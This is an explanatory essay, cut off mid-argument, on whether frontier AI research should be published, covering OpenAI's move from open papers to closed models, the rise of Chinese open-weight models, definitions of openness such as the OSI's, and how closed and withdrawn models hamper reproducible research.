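# Open or Closed: Whether Frontier AI Research Should Be Published

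## How AI research came to be partly closed

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Only a few companies can build one, and for about a decade researchers, companies and governments have argued over how much of that work should be public. A developer can publish its methods, code, data and finished model, or withhold any of them. Supporters of publication want other people to check the results and build on them. Opponents warn that rivals could copy the work and that malicious people could misuse a powerful model. In the mid-2010s AI companies often published their research. By December 2026 the developers of the strongest models kept those models on their own computers, while several competitors, most of them Chinese, offered theirs for download.

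### How a developer makes a frontier model

The work begins with an architecture, the plan of the calculation that turns an input into an output. Most language models today use some version of the transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, worked out at Google. A transformer handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. From that list it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with every token's key to get a score for each pair, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and blends the values in those proportions. The numbers for "bank" can in this way take up information from "river" earlier in the sentence. As a formula:

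$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax converts scores into proportions. A full model stacks many of these layers. An engineer can rebuild an architecture from a few pages of description, so a developer that publishes its architecture has more or less given it away.

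Next, the developer assembles the training data by gathering text, discarding duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to use. In doing so, it learns a recipe of sources, filters and proportions that an outsider cannot easily guess from the finished model.

In training, the model predicts the next token in this text, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. The program repeats these steps an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model's weights. The processing power used in training and the chips that supply it are called compute. The developer also learns a good deal that isn't stored in the weights, such as which settings work and which runs failed. The weights are a file that is very expensive to produce but very cheap to copy, and anyone who has it can run and alter the model without asking permission.

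A freshly trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse bad requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they preferred. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how people wrote sample conversations for ChatGPT's training, playing both the user and the AI. OpenAI spent six months on repeated rounds of fine-tuning for GPT-4, with an added training signal for safety. In the one case where OpenAI reported the comparison, fine-tuning affected behaviour more than ability, as GPT-4 scored about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after it.

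A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation. This requires only the outputs, so anyone who collects enough of them can copy some of a model's abilities, even if the company that built it keeps the weights perfectly secure.

The last stage is deployment. The developer may post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Or it may keep the weights and let customers send text in and receive text back through an application programming interface (API), which makes the model closed. With an API, the company can monitor requests, filter them and cut off a customer. It also learns how people use the model, and it can publish that knowledge or keep it private.

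### From open papers to withheld methods

When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, AI research at companies was not especially secret. Fortune (2015) observed that such work often appeared in research papers, although commercial interests steered it. Google's transformer paper shows how much a company would publish in those years. Vaswani and colleagues gave the number and width of the layers, the two datasets, the chips, the hours of training, and the formula for the size of each adjustment, which rose over the first 4,000 steps and then fell. They also linked to their code. Their larger model took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight chips, so a reader with modest means could have repeated the experiment. Google's future rivals could use the design, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

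OpenAI promised to be more open than companies were. It was a non-profit, and its founders argued that having no financial obligations would let it put the public first. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. An early mission statement, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, also mentions publishing at the leading conferences and giving away software tools.

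OpenAI weakened the promise within three years. In its Charter, issued in the spring of 2018, it said that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. OpenAI's representative Jack Clark (2018) attached the Charter to his testimony before the US House of Representatives that April. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's annual tax filings and found that the 2018 version also dropped a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

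The Charter's sentence on publishing gives safety and security as the only grounds for withholding. Money entered the explanation two years later. OpenAI had released its 2019 model GPT-2 in stages and, after it saw no significant misuse, as OpenAI later recounted, published the full weights. With the much more capable GPT-3 it chose differently. It published a paper on the model in May 2020, but, as TechTalks reported, developers could only buy access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this:

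- Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations besides big companies could have used the weights, whereas an API would serve small businesses as well.
- An API let OpenAI respond to misuse, while nobody can adjust access to a model after its weights are public.

The argument from size supports offering an API, but not withholding the weights. OpenAI could have offered an API and published the weights too, and small businesses would have lost nothing. Only revenue and control over misuse are reasons to withhold the weights, and they are still the main reasons closed developers have.

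OpenAI had at least published GPT-3's method, but it withheld GPT-4's when it released the model in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers exam results at length, including a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It gives a two-sentence outline of how OpenAI built the model and omits further details "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

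| | Vaswani and colleagues on the transformer | OpenAI on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full description, including size | "Transformer-style"; no size |
| Data | Two standard translation datasets of 4.5 million and 36 million sentence pairs | Some public data, some under licence; no account of how OpenAI assembled it |
| Hardware and compute | Eight P100 chips, 3.5 days for the larger model | No details |
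| Training method | Optimiser, schedule and other settings | Next-token prediction, then human feedback; no settings |
| Code | Code for training and evaluation | Code for testing models |

Even the mathematics in the GPT-4 report has a gap where the compute should be. OpenAI showed that it could forecast the model's final error, or loss, from much smaller models by fitting the curve

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

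where C is training compute and c is an error that no amount of compute removes. The forecast was accurate, though OpenAI had fitted the curve to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But on the chart GPT-4's own compute counts as 1 and everything else is a fraction of it. A reader can see that the method worked and cannot tell how much compute it took.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the same month, noted that the report lacked almost all the details needed to understand the architecture. The paper's attempt to estimate the model's size from the published scaling claims suggests how little they revealed. A model of the estimated size would have required about 28 trillion tokens of training text, twenty times the largest dataset anyone had then reported.

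OpenAI did not say how much competition and safety each contributed to its decision to withhold technical details. Either concern could have led it to withhold the same information, so nobody outside the company could tell which one had. It did say that it planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

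### DeepSeek and the return of open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that many people took as proof that the American lead was smaller than they had thought. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that month that DeepSeek had reduced his company's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing.

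The effect in China was larger. According to Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website where developers post models for download, the Chinese search company Baidu went from no releases there in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before. Baidu's chief executive had until then argued for closed models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarised a Stanford analysis, which found that by September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site, and 63% of newly fine-tuned models there were built on Chinese models.

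OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, gave Fortune a commercial explanation for the plan, whereas Altman's remark suggests a change of heart. Rao argued that profit was moving from models to the products that companies build around them, and that an open-weight model would help OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published later in the newsletter Interconnects, took the strength of gpt-oss as a sign that American developers still had opportunities, even though Qwen's lead in adoption looked impossible to overturn in 2026.

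### The position in December 2026

The strongest models available to the public are closed. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, shows closed models in the top four places on a widely used performance index as of 1 September, and open models in the next four. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, a narrower comparison by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), also puts closed models ahead. For each major open-weight model, Raschka identified the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

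These intervals show no steady trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out. Other estimates are similar. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn survey, gives two to five months and adds that most of the top open models on Hugging Face, ranked by popularity, are Chinese.

Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe, so outsiders can use these models but could not rebuild them. Some are also too big for most people to run. Kimi K3, the July predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's large data-centre chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). K3 was still important enough that, when the US government considered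 restricting the use of such models, more than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter defending them, according to ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a translated opinion piece.

Raschka's figures also leave out whatever the companies have not released, and those companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an unreleased research version of Claude that made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of those zeros behave as the conjecture requires, and the model raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic published the proof in a form that a computer can verify.

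The arguments over cases like these mix three questions: whether anyone outside a company can check its results, who holds the resources that the research requires, and what is safe to release. An answer to one does not settle the others. Any mathematician can check Anthropic's proof, but doing so does not show whether the model behind it would be safe to publish. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but only those who can afford the chips can run it. A developer that published everything, including its training code, would make its claims as easy to check as possible, but it could not take the model back from someone who misused it.

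## What "open" and "closed" mean

A developer that has trained a model can publish its weights, earlier copies of the weights, its architecture, the data, the code that trained it, the code that runs it, the test results, and a paper about it. The developer also chooses a licence, which sets out what other people may do with whatever it publishes. These decisions are separate, so two models that people call open may have little in common.

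### What each part lets an outsider do

A paper lets other engineers learn from the developer's method, and they learn more when it gives more detail. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), has tables of how much text the developers used at each step, how many steps they ran and how large the adjustments were. Someone training a similar model could start from those settings instead of paying to search for them.

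An engineer can build the model's structure from the architecture, but the structure is useless until somebody trains it or fills it with finished weights. Inference code is the program that loads the weights and runs the model. Without the architecture and inference code, the weights are only a long list of numbers. Anyone who has all three can use the model on their own machines, keep their data private, study the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it, including to remove its refusals.

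To rebuild the model, an outsider also needs the training code and the data. The data is also useful by itself. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the model in *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nemotron, a group of datasets from the chip company Nvidia, which spared the developers much of the work of collecting text. People can also search public data for problems. Investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset for training image generators. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a law-review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, counts this among the harms of openness. But it also shows the value of inspection, since outsiders could not have searched a secret dataset.

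Copies of the weights from partway through training, called checkpoints, help researchers find out when a model picked up an ability or a fault. Developers also use them for further training. The K2-Horizon team began a later stage of training its largest model from the average of four checkpoints, saved 1,500 steps apart, which nobody could repeat with only the final weights.

Test results let customers compare models without running the tests themselves. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, lists scores on more than forty tests, with notes on how the company ran many of them. The licence determines what people may legally do with the files.

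### Solaiman's gradient of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a model on a scale with six levels, using releases from 2018 to 2022:

- Fully closed: only the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
- Staged: the developer releases the model in steps and studies possible harms in between. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
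- Hosted: people use the model through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- API: customers connect their own software to the model, as with GPT-3, and can sometimes fine-tune it.
- Downloadable: people can get the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the data.
- Fully open: every part is public. The research collective EleutherAI released its model GPT-J in this way, along with the dataset, called the Pile.

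Further down the list, outsiders can inspect more and the developer can control less. Even an API can reveal details the developer has not announced. Outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by running a standard set of tests through OpenAI's API.

The staged level doesn't fit well with the others because it describes a timetable. GPT-2 started at that level and ended up downloadable. The developer must also decide who gets access, which Solaiman treats as a separate choice. It can offer a hosted model, an API or a download to everyone or only to people it approves. Approval is unreliable for downloads because an approved person can share the file. Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered a hosted version.

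### The Open Source AI Definition

Solaiman's scale has no threshold for calling a model open. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, set one for AI. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the OSI calls data information.

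Data information is a description of all the training data, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer does not have to release the data itself, but must list the data that others can find publicly or buy, and where to get it.

At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and the software company Suse, endorsed the definition, but discontent with it was growing, according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024). Kühn (2024), a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, made the central objection in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*. He argued that the public must be able to reproduce the process that created a system, and that this is impossible without enough disclosure of the training sets. In his account, the OSI saw no point in a definition that no existing system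 could meet, so it fitted the definition to products companies had already built.

Kühn was less certain about the right rule. He considered fully public, freely licensed training data the ideal, but thought a good answer might take a decade to find. Programmers had used free software widely for at least twelve years before the OSI published its software definition in 1999. He wanted the OSI to call its AI document a set of recommendations and wait.

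The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives two main arguments for letting developers withhold data. The first is that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need its original data. The volunteers who helped draft the definition thought the training and data-processing code mattered more. The second is that developers may have the legal right to train on medical records or copyrighted text but not to share them, so requiring them to release all their data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. With a good enough description of the data, a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients' records.

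The argument about modification is sound, but the definition also includes the freedom to study a system, and the OSI says that open data is the best way to do that. The legal argument justifies withholding only data that a developer cannot legally share, not data it would prefer to keep. The OSI seems to accept this in its answers, which say that developers must share all the training data they legally can, but the definition requires only a description and a list.

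Most developers do not meet even the weaker standard, as the missing data recipes in Mozilla's survey suggest. When the OSI's volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing parts, unsuitable legal terms or both. The OSI cautioned that these results were not certifications.

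### Openwashing

Critics accuse a company of openwashing when it takes credit for openness while withholding important parts of a model or restricting their use. Calling a model open source brings goodwill, outside contributors and, in some places, legal advantages. Meta's promotion of Llama as open source is a prominent example of openwashing, because Llama 2 failed the OSI's trial. The OSI has little power to object because, as Kühn pointed out, it did not pursue a trademark on "open source" in its early days.

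The simplest way for a company to avoid the charge is to name the part it has released. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not claiming that its licence was open source. Moonshot still uses the vaguer word when it advertises K3 as the first "open" model of around three trillion parameters. OpenAI also describes gpt-oss as open-weight, although "OSS" usually stands for open-source software.

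### Openness, access, transparency and accountability

People often use "open" to mean four different things. Strictly, openness means anyone may take and reuse something. Access means a person can use it, transparency means outsiders receive information about it, and accountability means somebody must answer for what it does.

A developer can provide access to a model without being transparent about it, and vice versa. OpenAI gave its customers access to GPT-4 but disclosed little about it. DeepMind described its language model Gopher in a paper but did not let outsiders use it.

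Openness does not guarantee access either. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the decision to release a system from people's ability to use it, which depends on their resources, how easy the system is to use and whether it suits their needs. The smaller gpt-oss model and Kimi K3 are both downloadable, but far more people can run the gpt-oss model. It needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, while Kimi K3's weights take up about a hundred times as much.

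Accountability is the hardest of the four to get from a release. Moonshot disclaims liability for any damage that K3 causes, as developers normally do in open-source licences. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that other people will build systems on these models and make their own decisions about safety. A closed developer keeps more control, so it is easier to identify as the responsible party, but control does not oblige it to answer questions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that outsiders could not verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. Accountability requires someone with the legal or contractual authority to demand answers.

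### Six hard cases

Solaiman's scale and the OSI's definition give the following results for six kinds of release:

| Case | What outsiders get | What they lack | Solaiman's level | OSI definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Weights, inference code, a permissive licence | Training code, data, a full description of the data | Downloadable | Does not meet it |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Weights, code, a technical report | Complete training data; permission for every commercial use | Downloadable | Does not meet it |
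| OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 | Weights, code, information about the data | Nothing that the definition requires | Fully open or close to it | Passed the trial |
| Meta's Llama 2, under a restrictive licence | Weights | Freedom to use it for any purpose | Downloadable | Failed the trial |
| A closed model that customers can fine-tune | Their own version of the model, on the company's computers | Weights, code, data | API | Does not meet it |
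| DeepMind's Gopher, a paper without weights | An account of the method and results | Any use of the model | Fully closed | Does not meet it |

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, and added a usage policy. The main obstacle to meeting the OSI's definition is the lack of information about the training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the data in one sentence, as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which is too little for anyone to build an equivalent dataset.

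Kimi K3 is not fully open in either data or permission. Moonshot published a 47-page report on its training methods (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*), but it did not release the complete training data or every part of the training process (Digital Trends, *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*).

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use K3 internally for free, but a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. All their revenue counts, whether or not it comes from K3. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, called the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The previous year's licence for Kimi K2 had only required very large products to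 display the model's name, and Moonshot kept a similar rule for K3.

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can change how it behaves, which is part of what the OSI means by freedom to modify. But the customer cannot take the altered model elsewhere, and the company can end the arrangement. Solaiman's scale ranks Gopher as less open than a model behind an API, even though a reader of DeepMind's paper might learn far more about Gopher than a paying customer learns about the API model. This is a weakness of the scale, which mainly measures how much people can do with a model and not how much they know about it.

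### Whether the two words are too coarse for policy

Nobel and colleagues argue that the simple division into open and closed comes from software, where openness depended mostly on access to the source code. They divide an AI system into eight components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a company's standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Each can be more or less open, and opening a component can serve one public goal while harming another. They warn that if lawmakers treat openness as all or nothing, an outright ban can look like a natural option. A government that considered the components separately could, for example, require a company to disclose records of how its system performs without requiring it to publish the weights.

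Özcan and colleagues also reject the division and consider "open-weight" too broad a category for regulation. In July 2025, some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others on the list. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open a model only as far as the evidence about its risks supports.

But they also treat weights as a special case, because releasing them has "no undo button". OpenAI gave this reason for keeping GPT-3 behind an API and repeated it when it released gpt-oss. A licence is a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

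Releasing a model's weights differs from publishing a paper or dataset because it leaves the recipient much less work to do. Someone with only a paper still has to gather data, pay for compute and train a model, while the weights are the result of that work. Irreversibility alone does not set weights apart, since a published paper or dataset is just as hard to take back. Policymakers therefore have good reason to draw a sharp line at the release of weights, even if they stop dividing whole systems into open and closed. How cautious they should be about a release depends on what the particular model can do.

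## What reproducibility requires

Scientists trust a result more when other people can obtain it too. This gives them a reason to want frontier models published, because outsiders can't repeat an experiment if they can't get the model it used. But people use "reproducibility" for at least three kinds of check, and each requires the developer to share different things.

### Three ways to check a result

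Suppose a researcher reports that a model answered 80% of a set of medical questions correctly. To rerun the experiment, another team would need the questions, the exact wording of the prompts, the settings, the program that scored the answers and the same version of the model. The team would not need to know how the developer had trained the model, and could use it through an API as long as the developer kept that version available and unchanged.

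Suppose a developer claims that a new way of filtering text made its model better at medicine. To test this, another team would have to train the model from scratch twice, once with the filter and once without. That takes the training data, code, settings, architecture and enough compute. The finished weights would not help much, because they are the product of the process the team wants to examine. A rebuilt model's weights would not exactly match the original's, because training starts from random values, so the team would compare how the models behave.

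A team can also confirm a general claim with a new experiment. For example, it can test whether models answer medical questions better when they write out their reasoning by putting different questions to different models, using its own code. The team needs only a clear account of the claim and the method, and it can do the work after the original model is no longer available.

| Check | What the team needs | What success shows |
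|---|---|---|
| Rerun the experiment | The same model version, prompts, settings and scoring code | The reported result was not a mistake or an accident |
| Rebuild the model | Training data, training code, settings, architecture, compute | The recipe produces the model's abilities |
| Confirm the claim by other means | A clear description of the claim and method | The claim holds beyond one model and one test |

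The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, calls a result reproducible if an independent group can get it "using the author's own artifacts", and replicable if the group can get it with artifacts it made itself. Experiments on commercial AI models do not fit either definition well. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published experiments on OpenAI's models. Their work fell somewhere between the two definitions because they had the original researchers' code, often with gaps, but the models could have changed since the original experiments.

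### What researchers cannot learn from a closed model

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) work out which scientific claims a closed model can support. They define a closed model as a service that takes in and returns text through steps the user cannot see. This definition fits a chat website better than an API with adjustable settings, though they think an API removes few of the difficulties. They identify three problems.

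They call the first the versioning problem. If a researcher tests a model today and calls it "GPT-4o" in a paper, that name may refer to a different model next year. Companies update their services, sometimes without an announcement, and a small update can change behaviour in ways nobody predicted. Companies also withdraw old versions. Even a version that stays available may run on different chips or with less precise weights than before, and companies rarely disclose such details.

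A company could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving people good reason to trust that it will do both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all of this. OpenAI does some of it. It sells dated versions, called snapshots, and promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, with an exception for safety and legal concerns.

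The credit assignment problem is that a user cannot tell which part of a service produced an answer. A chat product may add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web, pass sums to a calculator and filter the reply. If the product does well at arithmetic, either the language model or the calculator may have produced the correct answers. A researcher can measure how well the whole product performs, but cannot say why it outperforms another or credit the result to the model's design.

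The information restriction problem arises because text is only a small part of what a model computes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and many tests depend on those probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater as a substitute. A model that captures something about the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the stuffing, even if neither is the most probable word. A researcher who sees only the chosen word can't make this comparison. They could ask the model which word is more plausible, but this tests its ability to answer questions about language, and earlier research suggests that larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage there. Closed models also give no access to their internal calculations, which some researchers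 study directly.

Open weights solve most of this. Anyone with the file has a fixed version, can run the model without the surrounding product, and can read every probability and every internal value. Michaelov and colleagues apply the three problems to six research goals:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a thing (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
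| Produce a candidate solution that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate how a model behaves | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if someone solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need the data or training code |

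The top two rows cover some of the most impressive results from closed models. Once a model has translated a difficult text well, we know that a machine can do it, whatever happens to the model afterwards. A proof that people can check, such as Anthropic's on the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis, does not depend on the model either. The first goal requires very little, though, because an existence proof shows only that a system did something at least once, not how often it would succeed or whether its successor could do it too.

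Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in research on how AI affects people. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial products, so a psychologist studying the effects of chatbots should generally test the chatbots people use.

They want journals and conferences to act on this analysis. Their proposed checklist asks researchers whether they make general claims about a model, whether other people can use the identical system, and whether they had enough information to support their claims. Reviewers could reject a paper whose authors don't justify using a closed model. That would be a large change, since closed models are common in research and becoming more common in many fields.

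The verdict "only in principle" seems too strict for some evaluations. A researcher who finds the same pattern in five versions of a closed model over two years has learned something about that family of models, even if nobody can rerun any single test. The versioning problem is most damaging when a study reports one exact figure for one model at one time, as many do.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

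A dispute in 2023 shows how much outsiders can discover when they can rerun a test. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on several tasks. In one task, they asked the model whether a number was prime and told it to think step by step. The first version of their paper used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 labelled 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

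The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in their newsletter. They argued that a test made only of primes cannot distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that always answers "prime". The arithmetic is simple. If a share p of the test numbers are prime, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\times a_{\text{prime}}+(1-p)\times a_{\text{composite}}$$

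where the two a's are the model's accuracy on primes and on composite numbers (those that are not prime). Take a model that knows nothing and always answers "prime". It gets every prime right and every composite wrong, so on a test made only of primes, where p is 1, it scores 100%. If an update makes it always answer "composite", it scores 0%. It was guessing before and it is guessing now, so its ability has not changed. On a balanced test, where p is one half, it scores 50% both times.

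Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same snapshots 500 composite numbers, which the original test had left out, and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of capability. They used "capability" to mean what a model can do under some prompt and "behaviour" to mean what it does under a particular one. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent and can change behaviour a great deal, while companies rarely repeat the expensive early training that gives a model its capabilities.

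Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the current version of the paper, dated October 2023, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improves from 49.6% to 76.2%. Their breakdown of the answers gives these totals for GPT-4:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes labelled correctly, of 500 | 488 (97.6%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| Composites labelled correctly, of 500 | 352 (70.4%) | 499 (99.8%) |
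| All numbers labelled correctly, of 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 511 (51.1%) |

The June column matches Narayanan and Kapoor's description. GPT-4 answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, so it did hardly better than chance. The March column fits their description less well, because a model that always answered "prime" could not have identified 352 composites.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams used composites of different difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factor below 30, so that no model could succeed by checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March model could apparently identify many easy composites but few hard ones.

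GPT-4's score on the balanced test therefore did fall, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but this still isn't good evidence that it lost ability. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in answers averaging 638 characters. In June, it didn't follow the instruction to think step by step and answered in about four characters. Chen and colleagues also ran the test without that instruction, and GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. This reduced the gap between the two versions from 33 points to 9, so most of the original decline came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction.

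The critics could support their objection with evidence, without needing the weights, because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' answers and OpenAI still offered both snapshots. But such tests were possible only while OpenAI kept the models available. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's record of withdrawn models, the company shut down the March snapshot on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June one for 23 October. By mid-November the June snapshot was no longer on the company's list of upcoming shutdowns, and researchers can no longer test a third set of numbers on either model.

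### Codex and other withdrawn models

Researchers had more than three years to test GPT-4's first snapshot, but those who used Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code, got three days' notice of its shutdown. OpenAI had offered Codex as a free trial since 2021, and announced on Monday 20 March 2023 that it would shut the model down that Thursday. In the notice, which a user copied into the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI told customers to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo and said the change would let it invest more in its latest models.

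In *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published in AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan reported finding 96 computer-science papers on a preprint server with "Codex" in the abstract. They considered this an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere and work in progress. But a paper can mention Codex in its abstract without depending on it, so the number is a rough guide to how much research relied on the model.

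The replacement model could not make those papers reproducible. OpenAI presented GPT-3.5 Turbo as better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, while AI Snake Oil noted that it was worse than Codex in some settings. Who was right hardly matters for reproducibility, because a team that repeats a Codex experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and gets a different answer cannot tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

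After researchers complained, OpenAI offered continued access to Codex for "a limited period of time" to those whose applications it approved. Its record of withdrawn models gives two shutdown dates for the main Codex model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, which suggests that this access lasted about nine months. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, overlooks the programme and writes that no researcher could use Codex after the withdrawal, though this has been true since the programme ended. Other people can still read the papers and their data and try the ideas on newer models, but nobody can use OpenAI's service to rerun the experiments.

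Companies routinely withdraw models, though usually less quickly than in the Codex episode. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) analyses 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models, identified from the abstracts of 5,242 medical papers published between January 2022 and March 2026. Closed commercial models accounted for 77.7% of the uses. In 41.6%, the company had withdrawn the model before publication or had announced that it would do so within two years of publication. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a commercial model, was available for about sixteen months, and a third of the papers that used it came out after it was withdrawn.

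The 41.6% figure is already too low because Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o, with 1,318 uses, as having no retirement date. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the two remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, so most GPT-4o papers published since early 2025 now fall within the two-year limit. Wolfrath and colleagues used one of those versions to read the abstracts, so the withdrawal also affects their own study.

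Some models become unavailable faster than a journal could review a paper about them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a fifteen-model experiment that finished on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the models were no longer available. The researchers saved every raw answer, so others can still check how they scored the answers and drew their conclusions, but cannot put new questions to the ten missing models.

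### Does science require open frontier models?

Advocates of openness often draw a broad conclusion from cases like these. Their argument has two premises:

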